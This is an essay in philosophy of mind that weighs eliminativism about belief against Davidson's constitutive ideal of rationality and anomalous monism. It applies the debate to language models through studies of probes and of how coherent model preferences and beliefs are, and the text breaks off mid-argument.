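# The normativity of the mental as an argument against eliminating belief, and what it implies for AI systems

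## What eliminativism about belief claims and how it might be blocked

Eliminativism about belief is the view that beliefs and desires do not exist. Eliminativists hold that when we explain people by what they believe and want, we are using a theory of the mind, that this theory is false, and that its central notions will be abandoned, as demons and alchemical spirits were. Paul Churchland's *Eliminative Materialism and the Propositional Attitudes* (1981) is the best-known defence of the view. Donald Davidson and John McDowell developed an account of belief that would block Churchland's argument at its first step, the claim that these everyday explanations amount to a theory. On their account, to attribute a belief to a creature is to fit the creature into a pattern of reasons, according to standards of good reasoning. Philosophers call this the normativity of the mental. If Davidson and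 McDowell are right, neuroscientists could not show that belief does not exist in the way that chemists could for phlogiston, the substance once thought to escape from burning things.

The dispute is older than large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. But it bears on them because people who doubt that these systems believe anything often point to how they work inside.

### Folk psychology as a theory

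Ines drives past the petrol station near her house and stops at another one two kilometres on. Her passenger can explain that she wants to save money and believes the second station is cheaper. He can also say that she would have stopped at the first if she had thought the prices were equal. *Folk psychology* is the everyday practice of explaining and predicting behaviour in this way, by beliefs, desires and intentions. It comes easily to most people, though according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as a Theory* (1997), cultures differ in how readily their members use it.

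Ines's belief is a *propositional attitude*, Bertrand Russell's term for a mental state directed at something that can be true or false. She believes that the second station is cheaper, but she could also hope, fear or doubt that it is. Belief is the attitude eliminativists discuss most. Tümkaya (2026), in *Method Before Ontology*, gives a rough description of belief that not every philosopher would accept: a belief is true or false, responds to evidence at least under good conditions, cannot be adopted or dropped at will, stays fairly stable across situations, and is closely tied to rationality.

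The standard eliminativist argument has four premises.

1. Folk psychology is an empirical theory, which evidence could overturn.
2. Its posits, the things it supposes to exist in order to explain behaviour, are beliefs, desires and the other propositional attitudes.
3. The theory is badly false.
4. The posits of badly false theories do not exist.

It follows that there are no beliefs or desires.

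The first two premises are less radical than they look. William Ramsey, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Eliminative Materialism*, traces them to Wilfrid Sellars, who suggested in 1956 that people understand minds through a theoretical framework inherited from their culture. Sellars thought the framework was correct. Many philosophers who accept that beliefs exist also hold this view, called *theory-theory*.

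Churchland argued for it from the form of everyday explanations. To explain an event, he held, is to rely on a law, at least a rough and ready one, that connects the event with the conditions that explain it. Ines's passenger relies on something like this: anyone who desires p, believes that q would bring p about, and is able to bring q about will do so, unless a conflicting desire or a preferred strategy interferes. Generalisations of this sort have the same logical form as laws of physics, as a pair of Churchland's examples brings out:

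- For any x, f and m: if x has mass m and suffers a net force f, then x accelerates at f/m.
- For any x, p and q: if x believes that p, and x believes that if p then q, then, barring confusion, distraction and so on, x believes that q.

The physical law relates states through numbers, while the psychological law relates them through propositions, with entailment playing the role that division plays in the physical law. Churchland had a reply to people who say they simply notice their own beliefs. If the word "belief" gets its meaning from a network of laws, then a person who looks inward describes what she finds in the terms of a theory, and she can be certain and still mistaken, as the ancient observer was who saw the heavens turn.

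Churchland cited folk psychology's gaps, history and isolation as evidence that it is badly false. It sheds almost no light on sleep, mental illness, memory, or how someone catches a ball on the run. It has special trouble explaining learning, because a creature has to learn to handle propositional attitudes in the first place. It has also made little progress. People once used it to explain the wind and the sea but now apply it only to humans and the higher animals, and they explain one another hardly better than Sophocles did. Meanwhile, physics, biology and neuroscience have grown together into one account of the human animal, and the categories of folk psychology show no sign of reducing to anything in it. Churchland concluded only that a theory in this condition is "a serious candidate for outright elimination". In 1990 Ramsey, Stephen Stich and Joseph Garon added a conditional argument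 based on how certain neural networks store information.

Taken literally, the fourth premise is too strong. People held mistaken theories of light for centuries, but the physicists who replaced those theories identified light with electromagnetic radiation rather than concluding that it doesn't exist. By contrast, as Ramsey says in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, nothing in a modern account of schizophrenia or Tourette's syndrome is enough like a malevolent spirit to be called a demon. So the premise holds only where the theory is wrong about the features that a thing must have to count as a demon, or as a belief. It is unclear how wrong the theory must be. Stich, once a leading critic of belief, came to doubt that anyone could settle this in a principled way. If he is right, realists about belief are as badly off as eliminativists.

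Tümkaya goes further and disputes that the founders of eliminativism were chiefly concerned with what exists. He reads Quine, Feyerabend, Rorty and Stich as recommending a method for revising psychological notions in response to science, which may lead to denying that certain mental states exist. A follower of Davidson could accept a good deal of revision more easily than the flat claim that there are no beliefs.

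### Defending the theory, or denying that it is one

One natural reply is that folk psychology is a theory, and a good one. People predict each other's actions with great success, and Jerry Fodor, among others, took this as evidence that the theory is roughly true. Terence Horgan and James Woodward pointed out that a theory can leave many things unexplained without being false. That seems right, and it greatly weakens the objection that folk psychology leaves many phenomena unexplained. It is less effective against the charge of isolation, since a theory that fits with nothing else people know is doubtful even within its own domain. Horgan and others have also argued that folk psychology commits its users to very little about what goes on in the head, so few discoveries could contradict it. Eliminativists answer the appeal to success by pointing out that phlogiston theory also looked successful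 to people who had nothing better.

Both sides of this exchange agree that evidence settles whether beliefs exist, so this defense of belief depends on what neuroscience will find.

Other philosophers deny that Ines's passenger was theorising, or at least that he was theorising in the way a chemist does. Simulation theorists such as Robert Gordon and Alvin Goldman hold that people predict others by running their own decision-making on pretended beliefs and desires, without consulting a body of laws. Victoria McGeer and Tadeusz Zawidzki hold that the main function of folk psychology is to shape how people behave, which makes them more predictable.

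The appeal to norms belongs in this second camp. When the passenger credits Ines with a belief and a desire, he presents her stop as sensible in light of them. Davidson thought this was essential to attributing such attitudes. Demeter, in *Folk Psychology is not a Metarepresentational Device*, reports Davidson's view that rationality is a constitutive principle to which attributions of attitudes must conform if they are to explain anything. Physicists who attribute mass or charge are not bound by any such principle. Davidson concluded that the psychology of propositional attitudes is "not to be in competition with any natural science" (quoted in Stueber 2019, *Davidson, Reasons, and Causes*).

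Davidson insisted that a person's reasons for acting are also causes of the action, and Stueber observes that he continued to compare an interpreter's understanding to knowledge of a theory. He denied only that the interpreter and the neuroscientist offer rival answers to the same question. He also argued that scientists themselves need the framework of belief, because without it they could not ask whether any theory, including a theory of the brain, is objectively true. This goes beyond the claim that people cannot do without folk psychology. It also differs from Lynne Rudder Baker's defense of the commonsense conception of reality, which she held to be necessary for human flourishing.

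In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Ramsey replies to those who deny that folk psychology is a theory that eliminativists don't need it to be one. They need only claim that the concept of belief sets requirements which a state must meet, and that nothing in the world comes close to meeting them. Cherubs, for example, don't exist, even though talk of cherubs is not a scientific theory. This is a good reply to the appeal to norms. To answer it, Davidson and McDowell have to show not only that attributing beliefs differs from doing chemistry, but also that the requirements for having beliefs concern the pattern of reasons in what a creature says and does, so that a creature with enough of the pattern meets them whatever neuroscientists find inside its head.

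The appeal to normativity may also help the eliminativist. Stich argued in 1983 that the everyday way of assigning contents to beliefs works badly for young children and animals, and some philosophers conclude that a practice so bound up with norms has no place in a mature science of the mind. Even if they are right, it doesn't follow that there are no beliefs. Weeds exist although botanists have no use for the category, an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Churchland rejected the appeal more directly, denying that anything about folk psychology is essentially normative.

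### Language models and probes

How far this applies to machines depends partly on what the machines are. A language model is an artificial neural network, which consists of layers of simple, connected units. Each connection has a numerical *weight* that sets how strongly one unit affects the next. When the network processes text, each unit adds up its weighted inputs, applies a simple function to the sum and passes on the result, called its *activation*. Activations change with every input, while the weights stay fixed after training. Programmers don't choose the weights by hand; a training procedure adjusts them a little at a time, over millions or billions of examples, in whatever direction reduces the network's errors.

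The text reaches the network as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. In the first stage, *pretraining*, the network's task is to predict the next token across an enormous collection of books, websites and code, often trillions of words long. Formally, it learns to compute

P(tokenᵢ | token₁, token₂, …, tokenᵢ₋₁),

the probability of each possible next token given all the tokens before it. After "To be or not to", a trained model should give "be" a high probability. To produce a whole answer, the software picks a likely token, adds it to the text and runs the network again on the longer sequence. The dominant design, the *transformer*, has a mechanism that lets the network use the surrounding tokens in processing each one. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, illustrate it with a sentence about a student who chose a class "because it was easy": the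 mechanism allows the network to connect "it" with the class.

A pretrained model continues text plausibly but follows instructions poorly. In *post-training*, developers train it further on sample conversations. People also rank alternative responses, and developers adjust the model's weights so that it favours the kind people prefer. In further training on task rewards, the model attempts problems whose solutions a program can check, such as those in mathematics or coding, and the procedure reinforces whatever led to success. Many models learn to write a long *reasoning trace* before they answer, although Millière and Buckner cite evidence that the content of the trace can have surprisingly little to do with whether the answer is correct. Developers may then connect the model to a web browser, a database or a program that runs code, and let it work towards a goal over many steps. Engineers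 call the result an *agent*, though philosophers usually require more than this before they use the word.

Millière and Buckner use the term "redescription fallacy" for concluding from this history that a language model only predicts tokens and therefore believes nothing. This inference leaves out everything after pretraining, and it assumes that the objective that shaped a system fully describes what the system does. Researchers have to study the trained model itself to learn what it does, either by testing its behaviour or by examining its internals.

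Researchers can look inside a network with a *probe*, a small classifier that they train to read some property from the network's activations. To find out whether a model keeps track of grammatical number, for example, they give it sentences whose subjects they know to be singular or plural, record the activations at one layer, train the probe on some of the recordings and test it on the rest. If the probe does well on the new sentences, the activations carry information about number. That information might have no effect on what the model writes, so researchers also intervene on the activations. Millière and Buckner describe an experiment in which Lasri and colleagues (2022) erased the information about number from a model's activations and found that the model became worse at making verbs agree with their subjects. The same method can in principle be used for other properties, including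 the truth of a sentence, and a probe for truth begins to look like a detector of belief. But a belief can be mistaken, and even a successful probe and a successful intervention together do not establish what would make the internal state mistaken.

An architectural finding is any result about how a system works inside, as opposed to how it behaves. Philosophers disagree about how these findings bear on belief. According to Millière and Buckner's survey, Simon Goldstein and Benjamin Levinstein cautiously support using them. They think the findings give strong reason to credit models with internal representations, but they leave open whether these representations amount to beliefs. Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever think that anyone who can tell that a model has answered a question already has grounds to credit it with beliefs and intentions, and need not look inside.

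Davidson and McDowell's account seems, on a first reading, to favour Cappelen and Dever. If having beliefs is a matter of fitting a pattern of reasons, then a model's reliance on next-token prediction would count no more against its having beliefs than a person's reliance on neurons counts against theirs. This raises the question of whether findings about a model's architecture can still count for or against its having beliefs. It also raises the question of whether saying that a model has beliefs becomes a purely normative judgement about how people ought to interpret it, with nothing to discover.

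## The constitutive ideal of rationality

Davidson's case for tying belief to rationality rests on a thought experiment. An interpreter meets people whose language she has never heard and, without a dictionary or bilingual guide, has to work out what they mean, believe and want. Davidson called this task *radical interpretation*. He once wrote that all understanding of another person's speech involves it, but Ellis, in *The Relevance of Radical Interpretation*, points out that he later dropped this claim. He kept the thought experiment because it shows what the evidence for attitudes is and what anyone has to assume to attribute a belief to someone on that evidence.

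### Solving for belief and meaning together

The interpreter wants a theory that gives the conditions under which each of the speaker's sentences is true. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson*, a theory for German would entail that "Schnee ist weiss" is true if and only if snow is white. Davidson allowed her to start with one kind of evidence about the speaker's mind, namely when he holds a sentence true, even though she doesn't yet know what the sentence means.

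Suppose a speaker holds "Gavagai" true whenever a rabbit runs past, and at no other time. The sentence probably means that there is a rabbit. But if he believed that rabbits were the spirits of his ancestors, it might mean that an ancestor is passing. He holds the sentence true because of what it means and what he believes, and his interpreter knows neither. She can't find out his beliefs first, because she would learn most of them by understanding what he says.

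She solves this problem by holding belief fixed while she works out meaning. She assumes that the speaker is largely consistent and largely right, a rule that Davidson, following Quine, called the *principle of charity*. Its first part, *coherence*, is to look for logical order in his thought. This lets her identify the logical words first. For example, if he accepts a sentence with "blik" in front of it exactly when he rejects the sentence alone, "blik" probably means "not". The second part, *correspondence*, is to assume that he believes what she would believe in his surroundings. This lets her match sentences like "Gavagai" to the things that prompt them. She can then interpret sentences about the past, the gods or the price of grain, using the words they share with sentences she has already interpreted.

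Charity also rules out theories that fit the evidence by accident. Because snow is white and grass is green, a theory on which "Schnee ist weiss" is true if and only if grass is green gets that sentence's truth value right. But the theory would have to take "Schnee" to refer to grass, which would make German speakers wrong whenever they point at snow and say "Das ist Schnee".

The interpreter will still find some mistakes. If the speaker says "Gavagai" at dusk when a cat runs by, she could decide that the word means "rabbit, or cat at dusk", but it is simpler to suppose that he took the cat for a rabbit. Davidson thought that the notion of belief earns its place here, by accounting for the gap between what people hold true and what is true. "Error is what gives belief its point", as he put it in a line that Ellis quotes. (Several theories may fit equally well, and Davidson accepted that there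 is then no fact about which is correct.)

### Ramsey's method, with numbers

Desire adds another unknown. A person who accepts a bet may be confident of winning or may just want the prize very badly. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) notes the same difficulty for language models, where one choice fits different values if we suppose different beliefs. Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge philosopher and mathematician, solved the problem in 1926 for an agent whose language the interpreter understands, and Davidson borrowed his method.

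Ines, the driver who passes one petrol station for another, would rather have a concert ticket than a mug. The interpreter begins by looking for a proposition that Ines thinks exactly as likely to be true as false, and whose truth doesn't matter to her in itself. Let N be "the next car to pass has an even number plate". She offers Ines two gambles:

- the ticket if N is true, the mug if it is false;
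- the mug if N is true, the ticket if it is false.

If Ines is indifferent between them, then, with p for her degree of belief in N and u for the value she places on a prize,

p·u(ticket) + (1 − p)·u(mug) = p·u(mug) + (1 − p)·u(ticket).

This rearranges to (2p − 1)(u(ticket) − u(mug)) = 0. Ines prefers the ticket, so the second factor is not zero, and p must be ½. The interpreter has found Ines's degree of belief without knowing how much she wants either prize.

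She can now use N to scale Ines's desires. The zero and the unit are arbitrary, as they are for temperature, so she can set the mug at 0 and the ticket at 100. If Ines is indifferent between a free lunch and the first gamble, the lunch is worth ½·100 + ½·0 = 50. If Ines is indifferent between a bottle of wine and a gamble that gives her the ticket if N is true and the lunch if it is false, the wine is worth 75.

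Finally, the interpreter offers Ines a gamble in which she gets the ticket if the second petrol station is cheaper today and the mug if it isn't. She finds this as good as the bottle of wine. If q is her degree of belief that the second station is cheaper, then q·100 + (1 − q)·0 = 75, so q is 0.75.

The method works only if Ines can compare the prizes and her preferences are transitive and continuous. Transitivity means that if she prefers the ticket to the wine and the wine to the lunch, she prefers the ticket to the lunch. Continuity means that for any prize she ranks between two others, she likes some mixture of those two just as much. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) lists these conditions among four axioms that together guarantee such a scale.

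Ines also has to understand the gambles, and a radical interpreter can't yet explain them to her. In later work Davidson therefore took a different attitude as basic, that of preferring one sentence true to another. He used Richard Jeffrey's version of decision theory, which assigns values and probabilities to sentences directly. If a trivially true sentence has value 0, then for any sentence s,

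P(s)·V(s) + (1 − P(s))·V(not-s) = 0.

Someone for whom rain is worth −30 and a dry day +10 must believe to degree ¼ that it will rain. To apply the formula, the interpreter needs to know which expression means "not", and Davidson argued that she can work this out from the pattern of preferences alone. She then watches which events raise or lower the speaker's degree of belief in each sentence, and infers what the sentences mean as before.

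### Why charity is not just a good strategy

Davidson held that a creature can have beliefs and desires only if they largely fit the standards of rationality, so that rationality is constitutive of belief and desire. This makes his claim about charity stronger than an ordinary working assumption. A detective might assume that witnesses usually tell the truth while knowing that some groups of witnesses don't, but on Davidson's view there could be no group of believers whose attitudes were largely irrational.

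In *Mental Events* (1970), Davidson supported the claim by a comparison with length. If rod a is longer than rod b, and b is longer than c, then a is longer than c. Someone who measures three rods and finds that c is also longer than a will suspect that a rod expanded in her hand or that she misread a mark, rather than that length is not always transitive. If her comparisons kept going in circles whatever she did and whichever rods she used, she should conclude that she was not measuring length at all. Transitivity is part of what makes a quantity a length, and without it nobody could assign the numbers. Davidson thought the same of preference. If Ines chose the ticket over the wine, the wine over the lunch and the lunch over the ticket, and all her other choices were like this, she would have no desires for the interpreter to measure, rather than strange ones.

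Ellis objects that Davidson moves from what an interpreter needs to what belief is. This step assumes that minds are by nature open to interpretation, and Ellis finds almost no argument for that assumption in Davidson's work. A philosopher who takes beliefs to be inner states could reply that some believers may be uninterpretable. The objection is fair to raise against the thought experiment, but it applies less to the comparison with length, which concerns what has to be true for there to be a quantity, regardless of who measures it. However, the comparison supports only the coherence half of charity, and gives no reason to think that a believer must be mostly right about the world.

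### Irrational people

People are often incoherent. In 1983 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described a woman called Linda to 142 students as outspoken, bright and concerned with discrimination. They asked whether it was more probable that Linda is a bank teller or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. The second answer, which 85% of the students chose, can't be right. Every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, and a conjunction can never be more probable than one of its parts. Psychologists call this error the *conjunction fallacy*.

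Stich argued in *Could Man Be an Irrational Animal?* (1985) that results like this refute the claim that believers must be rational. The students made a systematic mistake, but nobody concluded that they had no beliefs. Stich later suggested that people can interpret others to the extent that others resemble them, including in their bad reasoning. If he is right, we learn as much about the interpreter as about rationality from the limits of interpretation.

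Christopher Cherniak objected in *Minimal Rationality* (1986) that no finite creature could keep its beliefs fully consistent. Checking just 138 independent beliefs with a truth table would require 2¹³⁸ lines, which would take longer than the universe has existed even if each line took only as long as light takes to cross a proton. He proposed that a believer must make some, but need not make all, of the inferences that are apparently appropriate given its beliefs and desires. The students Tversky and Kahneman tested easily meet this standard.

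Davidson replied to worries of this kind in *Incoherence and Irrationality* (1985). He accepted that people are often irrational, but he took irrationality to be a conflict among a person's own attitudes, in which she departs from standards she herself holds. To say that the students committed a fallacy, we have to suppose that they understood "bank teller", "and" and "more probable", and we suppose this because they usually use these words correctly. If someone judged every conjunction more probable than its parts, bet accordingly and saw no problem even after it was explained to him, we would have reason to doubt that he meant *and* by "and". So we can identify a mistake in reasoning only in someone who mostly reasons well. Davidson therefore held that whether a thinking creature is rational on the whole is not an empirical question.

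A Davidsonian could explain away every error by reinterpreting the words. Perhaps the students took "bank teller" to mean "bank teller who isn't a feminist". Tversky and Kahneman checked this by changing the first option to "a bank teller whether or not she is active in the feminist movement", and 57% of a new group still chose the conjunction. Most of those students were wrong, and Davidson can accept this because he needs to claim only that such errors could not be the general rule.

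He had also seen incoherence in the laboratory. In *Psychology as Philosophy* (1974) he described an experiment with Merrill Carlsmith in which people chose between the same pairs of options over several sessions, without remembering their earlier choices. At first their preferences contained cycles. After six sessions the cycles had almost disappeared, although nobody had corrected or rewarded the participants.

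Neither Davidson nor Cherniak said how much coherence is enough. A vague threshold can still exclude clearly incoherent systems, but it is hard to apply to a system that is very coherent in some respects and erratic in others.

### Do language models have coherent preferences?

Language models are one such case. They learn from text written by people who mostly make sense, so any single answer is likely to sound reasonable. On Davidson's account, attributing beliefs to a model depends on how its answers fit together.

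Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, found a great deal of order in models' preferences. They drew pairs from 500 short descriptions, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and asked 23 models which state of the world they would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They asked each question in both orders, pooled the answers, and fitted a utility to each description. In the largest models, preferences formed a cycle in fewer than 1% of the sampled triads. The value these models placed on a lottery was also close to the probability-weighted average value of its prizes, as Ramsey's method requires. When the question was open-ended, such as which painting to save from a burning museum, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

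Some of this order may come from the test. Mazeika and colleagues reported that OpenAI's GPT-4o valued lives in some countries above lives in others. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) asked the model about 11 of the same countries on a scale with a neutral midpoint, and it chose "No preference" for every pair. When they removed the midpoint, a ranking reappeared, though they scored it differently from Mazeika and colleagues. This casts doubt on the particular desire that Mazeika and colleagues attributed to GPT-4o, but it doesn't show that the model is incoherent, since valuing all lives equally is coherent. An interpreter with both sets of answers might reasonably attribute the forced choices to a habit of breaking ties.

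Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, tested whether the preferences extend to new cases. If a model prefers A to B, it should also prefer an improved version of A to B. They wrote seven versions of each of 100 statements, from least to most desirable, and compared every version with the same 30 other statements, 20 times each. A coherent model should never choose a better version less often than a worse one. Across 16 model configurations, this held for an average of 59.5% of the series of versions, ranging from 10.1% for a model without post-training to 80.1% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning on. Yet when the models compared two versions of the same statement directly, they picked the better one 97.3% of the time.

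The test is strict, since a dip from 0.50 to 0.48 is enough to fail a series, and most of the series rose overall. But Ajayi and colleagues also found no steady improvement with model size, contrary to Mazeika and colleagues. Reasoning before answering helped all three sizes of GPT-5.4, raising the smallest from 25.3% to 58.2%, but lowered GLM-4.5's score from 79.5% to 70.7%.

In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) report a more troubling result for anyone who wants to attribute values to these models. They asked five models, with reasoning switched off, which of two moral violations was worse, and read the answer from the probabilities of the first token. Of 60 sets of choices, 60% fitted a single ranking if the model had to follow it at least half the time, but only 13% did if it had to follow it nine times in ten. Reversing the order in which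 the two violations appeared, which has no bearing on which is worse, changed the ranking, or the pattern of failures to form one, in 26 of 30 cases. In one of these, the violation that Grok had ranked worst became its second least bad.

Pooling all the answers hid the problem, because four of the five models then seemed to share nearly the same sensible ranking. For three of them, that ranking matched none of the rankings from the separate sets. Mazeika and colleagues also pooled both orders, so their low rate of cycles doesn't rule out reversals like these. Wasson and colleagues note that people show order effects too.

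The inconsistency extends beyond moral questions and rankings. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) asked six models how much a customer described to them would pay for various flights, apartments and hotel rooms. If a model puts one flight at $300 and another at $240, it should put the difference between them at $60. But no single set of dollar values fitted the answers. These judgements are about the customer's preferences, so they bear more on what a model believes about the customer than on what it wants.

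One model may also contain several sets of preferences. Three voters can each have a transitive ranking (A over B over C, B over C over A, C over A over B) and still produce a cycle when they vote by majority. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, compared seven models on four tasks and found cycles that no single ranking with random noise could explain, even when the wording and order of the question stayed the same. A mixture of several transitive rankings often predicted the choices better. In dilemmas about whom a runaway car should hit, it took the equivalent of almost five rankings to model DeepSeek-R1 14B's choices and one to model Gemma 4 31B's. Chawla and colleagues claim only that the models behave *as if* they had these rankings. But if they are right, each ranking might meet Davidson's standard even though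 the model as a whole does not, and an interpreter would first have to decide whose preferences she was describing.

### Degrees of belief, and whether preferences guide action

The evidence about belief is more favourable. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, in effect ran the last step of Ramsey's method. Their prompts often stated the stakes, which fixed the desires, and they solved for belief. They gave the models 500 cases in each of three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, identifying the werewolf in a party game, and forecasting the results of social science experiments. For each case the model answered 16 questions, which asked for a probability, asked for a decision, or offered a bet at given odds. Smolin and Wilder inferred a single degree of belief from some of the answers and used it to predict the rest. For the most capable models,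 the predictions put pairs of cases in the right order about 80 to 95% of the time. Predictions for weaker models were much less accurate. Using two hidden numbers for each case instead of one did not detectably improve the predictions.

*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) found, however, that in medical diagnosis the probabilities models stated often did not capture everything that guided their decisions, although they missed little in the strongest models.

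For Davidson, a desire should also make sense of what an agent does. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) fitted utilities to the choices of seven models, and the utilities predicted new choices with 94.4% accuracy. They then gave the models writing and translation tasks and promised that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the work was judged best. Work done for a high-ranked outcome beat work done for a low-ranked one 51.2% of the time, no better than chance. The models could have done better, since work written after a plain instruction to make an effort won 76.8% of the time.

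A model might ignore the promise because it doesn't want the outcome or because it doesn't believe the sponsor will pay, so the interpreter faces Ramsey's problem again. The second explanation is not very convincing, since models did noticeably worse work for a harmful cause than with no sponsor at all. Together with the order effects, the result suggests that the fitted utilities mostly describe how models answer a certain kind of question.

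This is awkward for a Davidsonian who wants to credit models with beliefs, since Davidson held that nothing can have beliefs without also having desires. She could reply that the prompt supplies the goal, much as an employer does, and that a model which pursues the goal in line with a stable degree of belief shows a good part of the pattern. The strongest models plausibly meet Cherniak's minimal standard on narrow questions of fact, but there is much less reason to credit them with settled preferences of their own. Either way, the verdict depends on the experimental results. If the answers to Smolin and Wilder's 16 questions had been unrelated to one another, that would have counted heavily against crediting the model with beliefs, even without any evidence from inside the network.

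## Anomalous monism and the denial of strict psychophysical laws

Ines's belief that the second petrol station is cheaper leads her to press the brake, which is a physical event. So even if the pattern of her reasons settles what she believes, her beliefs must be connected somehow to what happens in her brain. Davidson called his account of this connection *anomalous monism*. He held that mental events are physical events (monism), but that no strict laws apply to them when we describe them as mental (which makes them anomalous).

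### Three principles that seem to conflict

In *Mental Events* (1970), Davidson started from three principles.

1. *Causal interaction*: at least some mental events have physical causes or physical effects.
2. *The nomological character of causality*: where one event causes another, a strict law covers the two events.
3. *The anomalism of the mental*: there are no strict laws by which anyone could predict or explain mental events.

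Davidson illustrates the first principle with the sinking of the battleship *Bismarck*. Someone's perceptions, calculations and decisions caused their body to move, and that movement caused the ship to sink.

The second and third principles seem to conflict. If Ines's decision to stop causes her foot to move, there must be a strict law that covers both events. The obvious candidate would link decisions of this kind to movements of that kind, but the third principle rules out such a law.

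Davidson's solution relies on the difference between an event and a description of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Anomalous Monism* gives the example of a bomb explosion that destroys a bridge and is also the most newsworthy event of the day. The most newsworthy event of the day caused the collapse, but no law connects newsworthiness with collapsing bridges. The relevant law applies to the explosion under another description. In the same way, a strict law could cover Ines's decision without mentioning decisions.

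It follows that her decision is a physical event. Let m be the decision and p the movement of her foot.

1. m caused p.
2. So m and p have descriptions under which a strict law covers them.
3. No strict law describes m in mental terms.
4. Only physics can supply strict laws, so the law describes m in physical terms.
5. An event with a physical description is a physical event, so m is a physical event.

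Philosophers call this conclusion *token identity*. A token is a particular event, such as Ines's decision this morning, while a type is a kind of event, such as deciding to stop. Earlier materialists expected to show that mental events are physical by finding laws between types, such as a law that pain always occurs with a certain brain state. Davidson drew the same conclusion from the absence of such laws. But his argument doesn't help identify which physical event the decision is.

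Davidson at first assumed the second principle without argument. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his later arguments for it support only laws that allow exceptions. Step 4 is also open to doubt, since a dualist has no reason to grant that only physics has strict laws.

### Reasons as causes

In the 1950s many philosophers, under Wittgenstein's influence, held that a person's reasons make sense of an action but do not cause it. Lepore and Ludwig describe how Davidson came to reject this view, which he attacked in *Actions, Reasons, and Causes* (1963). Suppose a man wants to swat a fly, relieve a cramp and greet a friend, and he moves his hand. Any of these desires would make sense of the movement, yet he may have moved his hand only because he wanted to greet his friend. Davidson explained this "because" by saying that the desire to greet his friend caused the action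 and the others did not. Anyone who denies that reasons are causes has to explain the difference another way.

A reason can also cause a movement in the wrong way. Davidson imagined a climber who wants to be rid of the second man on his rope. The thought unnerves him so much that he shakes the rope, and the other man falls. His desire caused the movement and would have made sense of it, but he did not shake the rope intentionally. Davidson doubted that anyone could spell out how a reason must cause a movement for the movement to be intentional. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Anomalous Monism* connects this doubt with his third principle, because a complete account would yield an exceptionless link between mental conditions and bodily movements.

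### Strict and non-strict laws

Churchland offered one law from physics and one from folk psychology as examples of the same logical form, but they differ in a way that matters to Davidson. The physical law relates a body's acceleration to the net force on it, which is the sum of all the forces, so it needs no "other things being equal" clause. It becomes inaccurate near the speed of light, but physicists could correct it with more physics. Davidson called a generalisation *homonomic* if, like this one, we can make it more precise in its own vocabulary, and strict once there is nothing left to add. A law that gives only probabilities can still be strict if it accounts for everything that could affect the outcome.

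The psychological law, about inferring q from p and *if p then q*, has an escape clause for confusion, distraction and so on. A psychologist could try to replace the clause with a full list of exceptions, perhaps specifying that the person is paying attention and has no wish to avoid the conclusion. But non-mental events, such as a blow to the head, can also prevent the inference, so to finish the list she has to use terms from outside psychology. Davidson called generalisations like this *heteronomic*, and he thought that most practical knowledge, and most science, consists of them. Ines's passenger needs only a generalisation of this kind to explain why she stopped.

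### From rationality to the absence of strict laws

The example of the blow to the head shows why no law in purely mental terms can be strict. Davidson also had to rule out strict *psychophysical* laws, which link mental terms with physical ones. An example would be a law that everyone in a certain brain state believes that it is raining.

1. A belief attribution has to fit the person's other attitudes and actions, by the standards of rationality, and an interpreter must be ready to revise it as she learns more.
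2. Physical descriptions do not have to meet these standards.
3. If a strict law linked a brain state to a belief, the brain state would settle whether the person had the belief, however badly it fitted everything else about her.
4. So there are no such laws, as long as "belief" keeps its meaning.

Henry Jackman, in *Belief, Rationality, and Psychophysical Laws*, illustrates the argument with an imaginary "cerebroscope" that can read brain states in any detail. Suppose everyone it has found in state @ has believed that rhubarb is nourishing. It then detects @ in a woman who calls rhubarb poison, refuses to eat it and warns her children about it. On Davidson's view, we should say that she lacks the belief, even though the device has read her brain correctly. Jackman compares the case to chess. Every small wooden tower we have seen may have been a rook, but a piece counts as a rook because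 of how it moves, and someone could use a piece of another shape as one.

Davidson said he had no proof of his conclusion. He allowed that some physical description might happen to apply to all and only the events of a certain mental kind, but he thought we would have no reason to believe such a generalisation was more than roughly true.

The third premise is the hardest to defend. Mental and physical descriptions are held to different standards, but this doesn't show that the standards ever give conflicting results. Beliefs depend on one another, but so do measurements of length, so this doesn't support the premise either. The complexity of human behaviour doesn't support it, because a strict law about when a struck match lights would also be very complicated.

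Jaegwon Kim proposed a more rigorous version in 1985. Let M₁ be the state of believing both that p and that p entails q, and M₂ the state of believing that q. If rationality is constitutive of belief, then M₁ → M₂ holds necessarily. Suppose strict laws linked these states to physical ones, P₁ ↔ M₁ and P₂ ↔ M₂. By substitution we get P₁ → P₂, which would make a law of physics necessary when it could have been otherwise. Kim argued that we have to give up the linking laws to avoid this result.

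However, Davidson thought that people sometimes fail to draw obvious conclusions, so for him M₁ → M₂ isn't strict. The version of the argument in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy avoids this problem by adding "other things being equal." But it is unclear whether the substitution is legitimate, because swapping two terms for the same thing can make a true claim about necessity false. Eight is necessarily greater than seven, and the number of planets is eight, but it isn't necessary that there are more than seven planets.

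### Jackman's dilemma

Jackman objects that Davidson relies on two ideas of rationality. On the *robust* reading, a rational person is consistent, draws all the consequences of her beliefs, follows the evidence and wants appropriate things. It is hard to see how a physical theory could capture all this. But believers often fall short of this standard, as the students in the Linda experiment did. If the cerebroscope reports that a man believes rhubarb is nourishing, a conflict with some remote consequence of his other beliefs is little reason to doubt the report.

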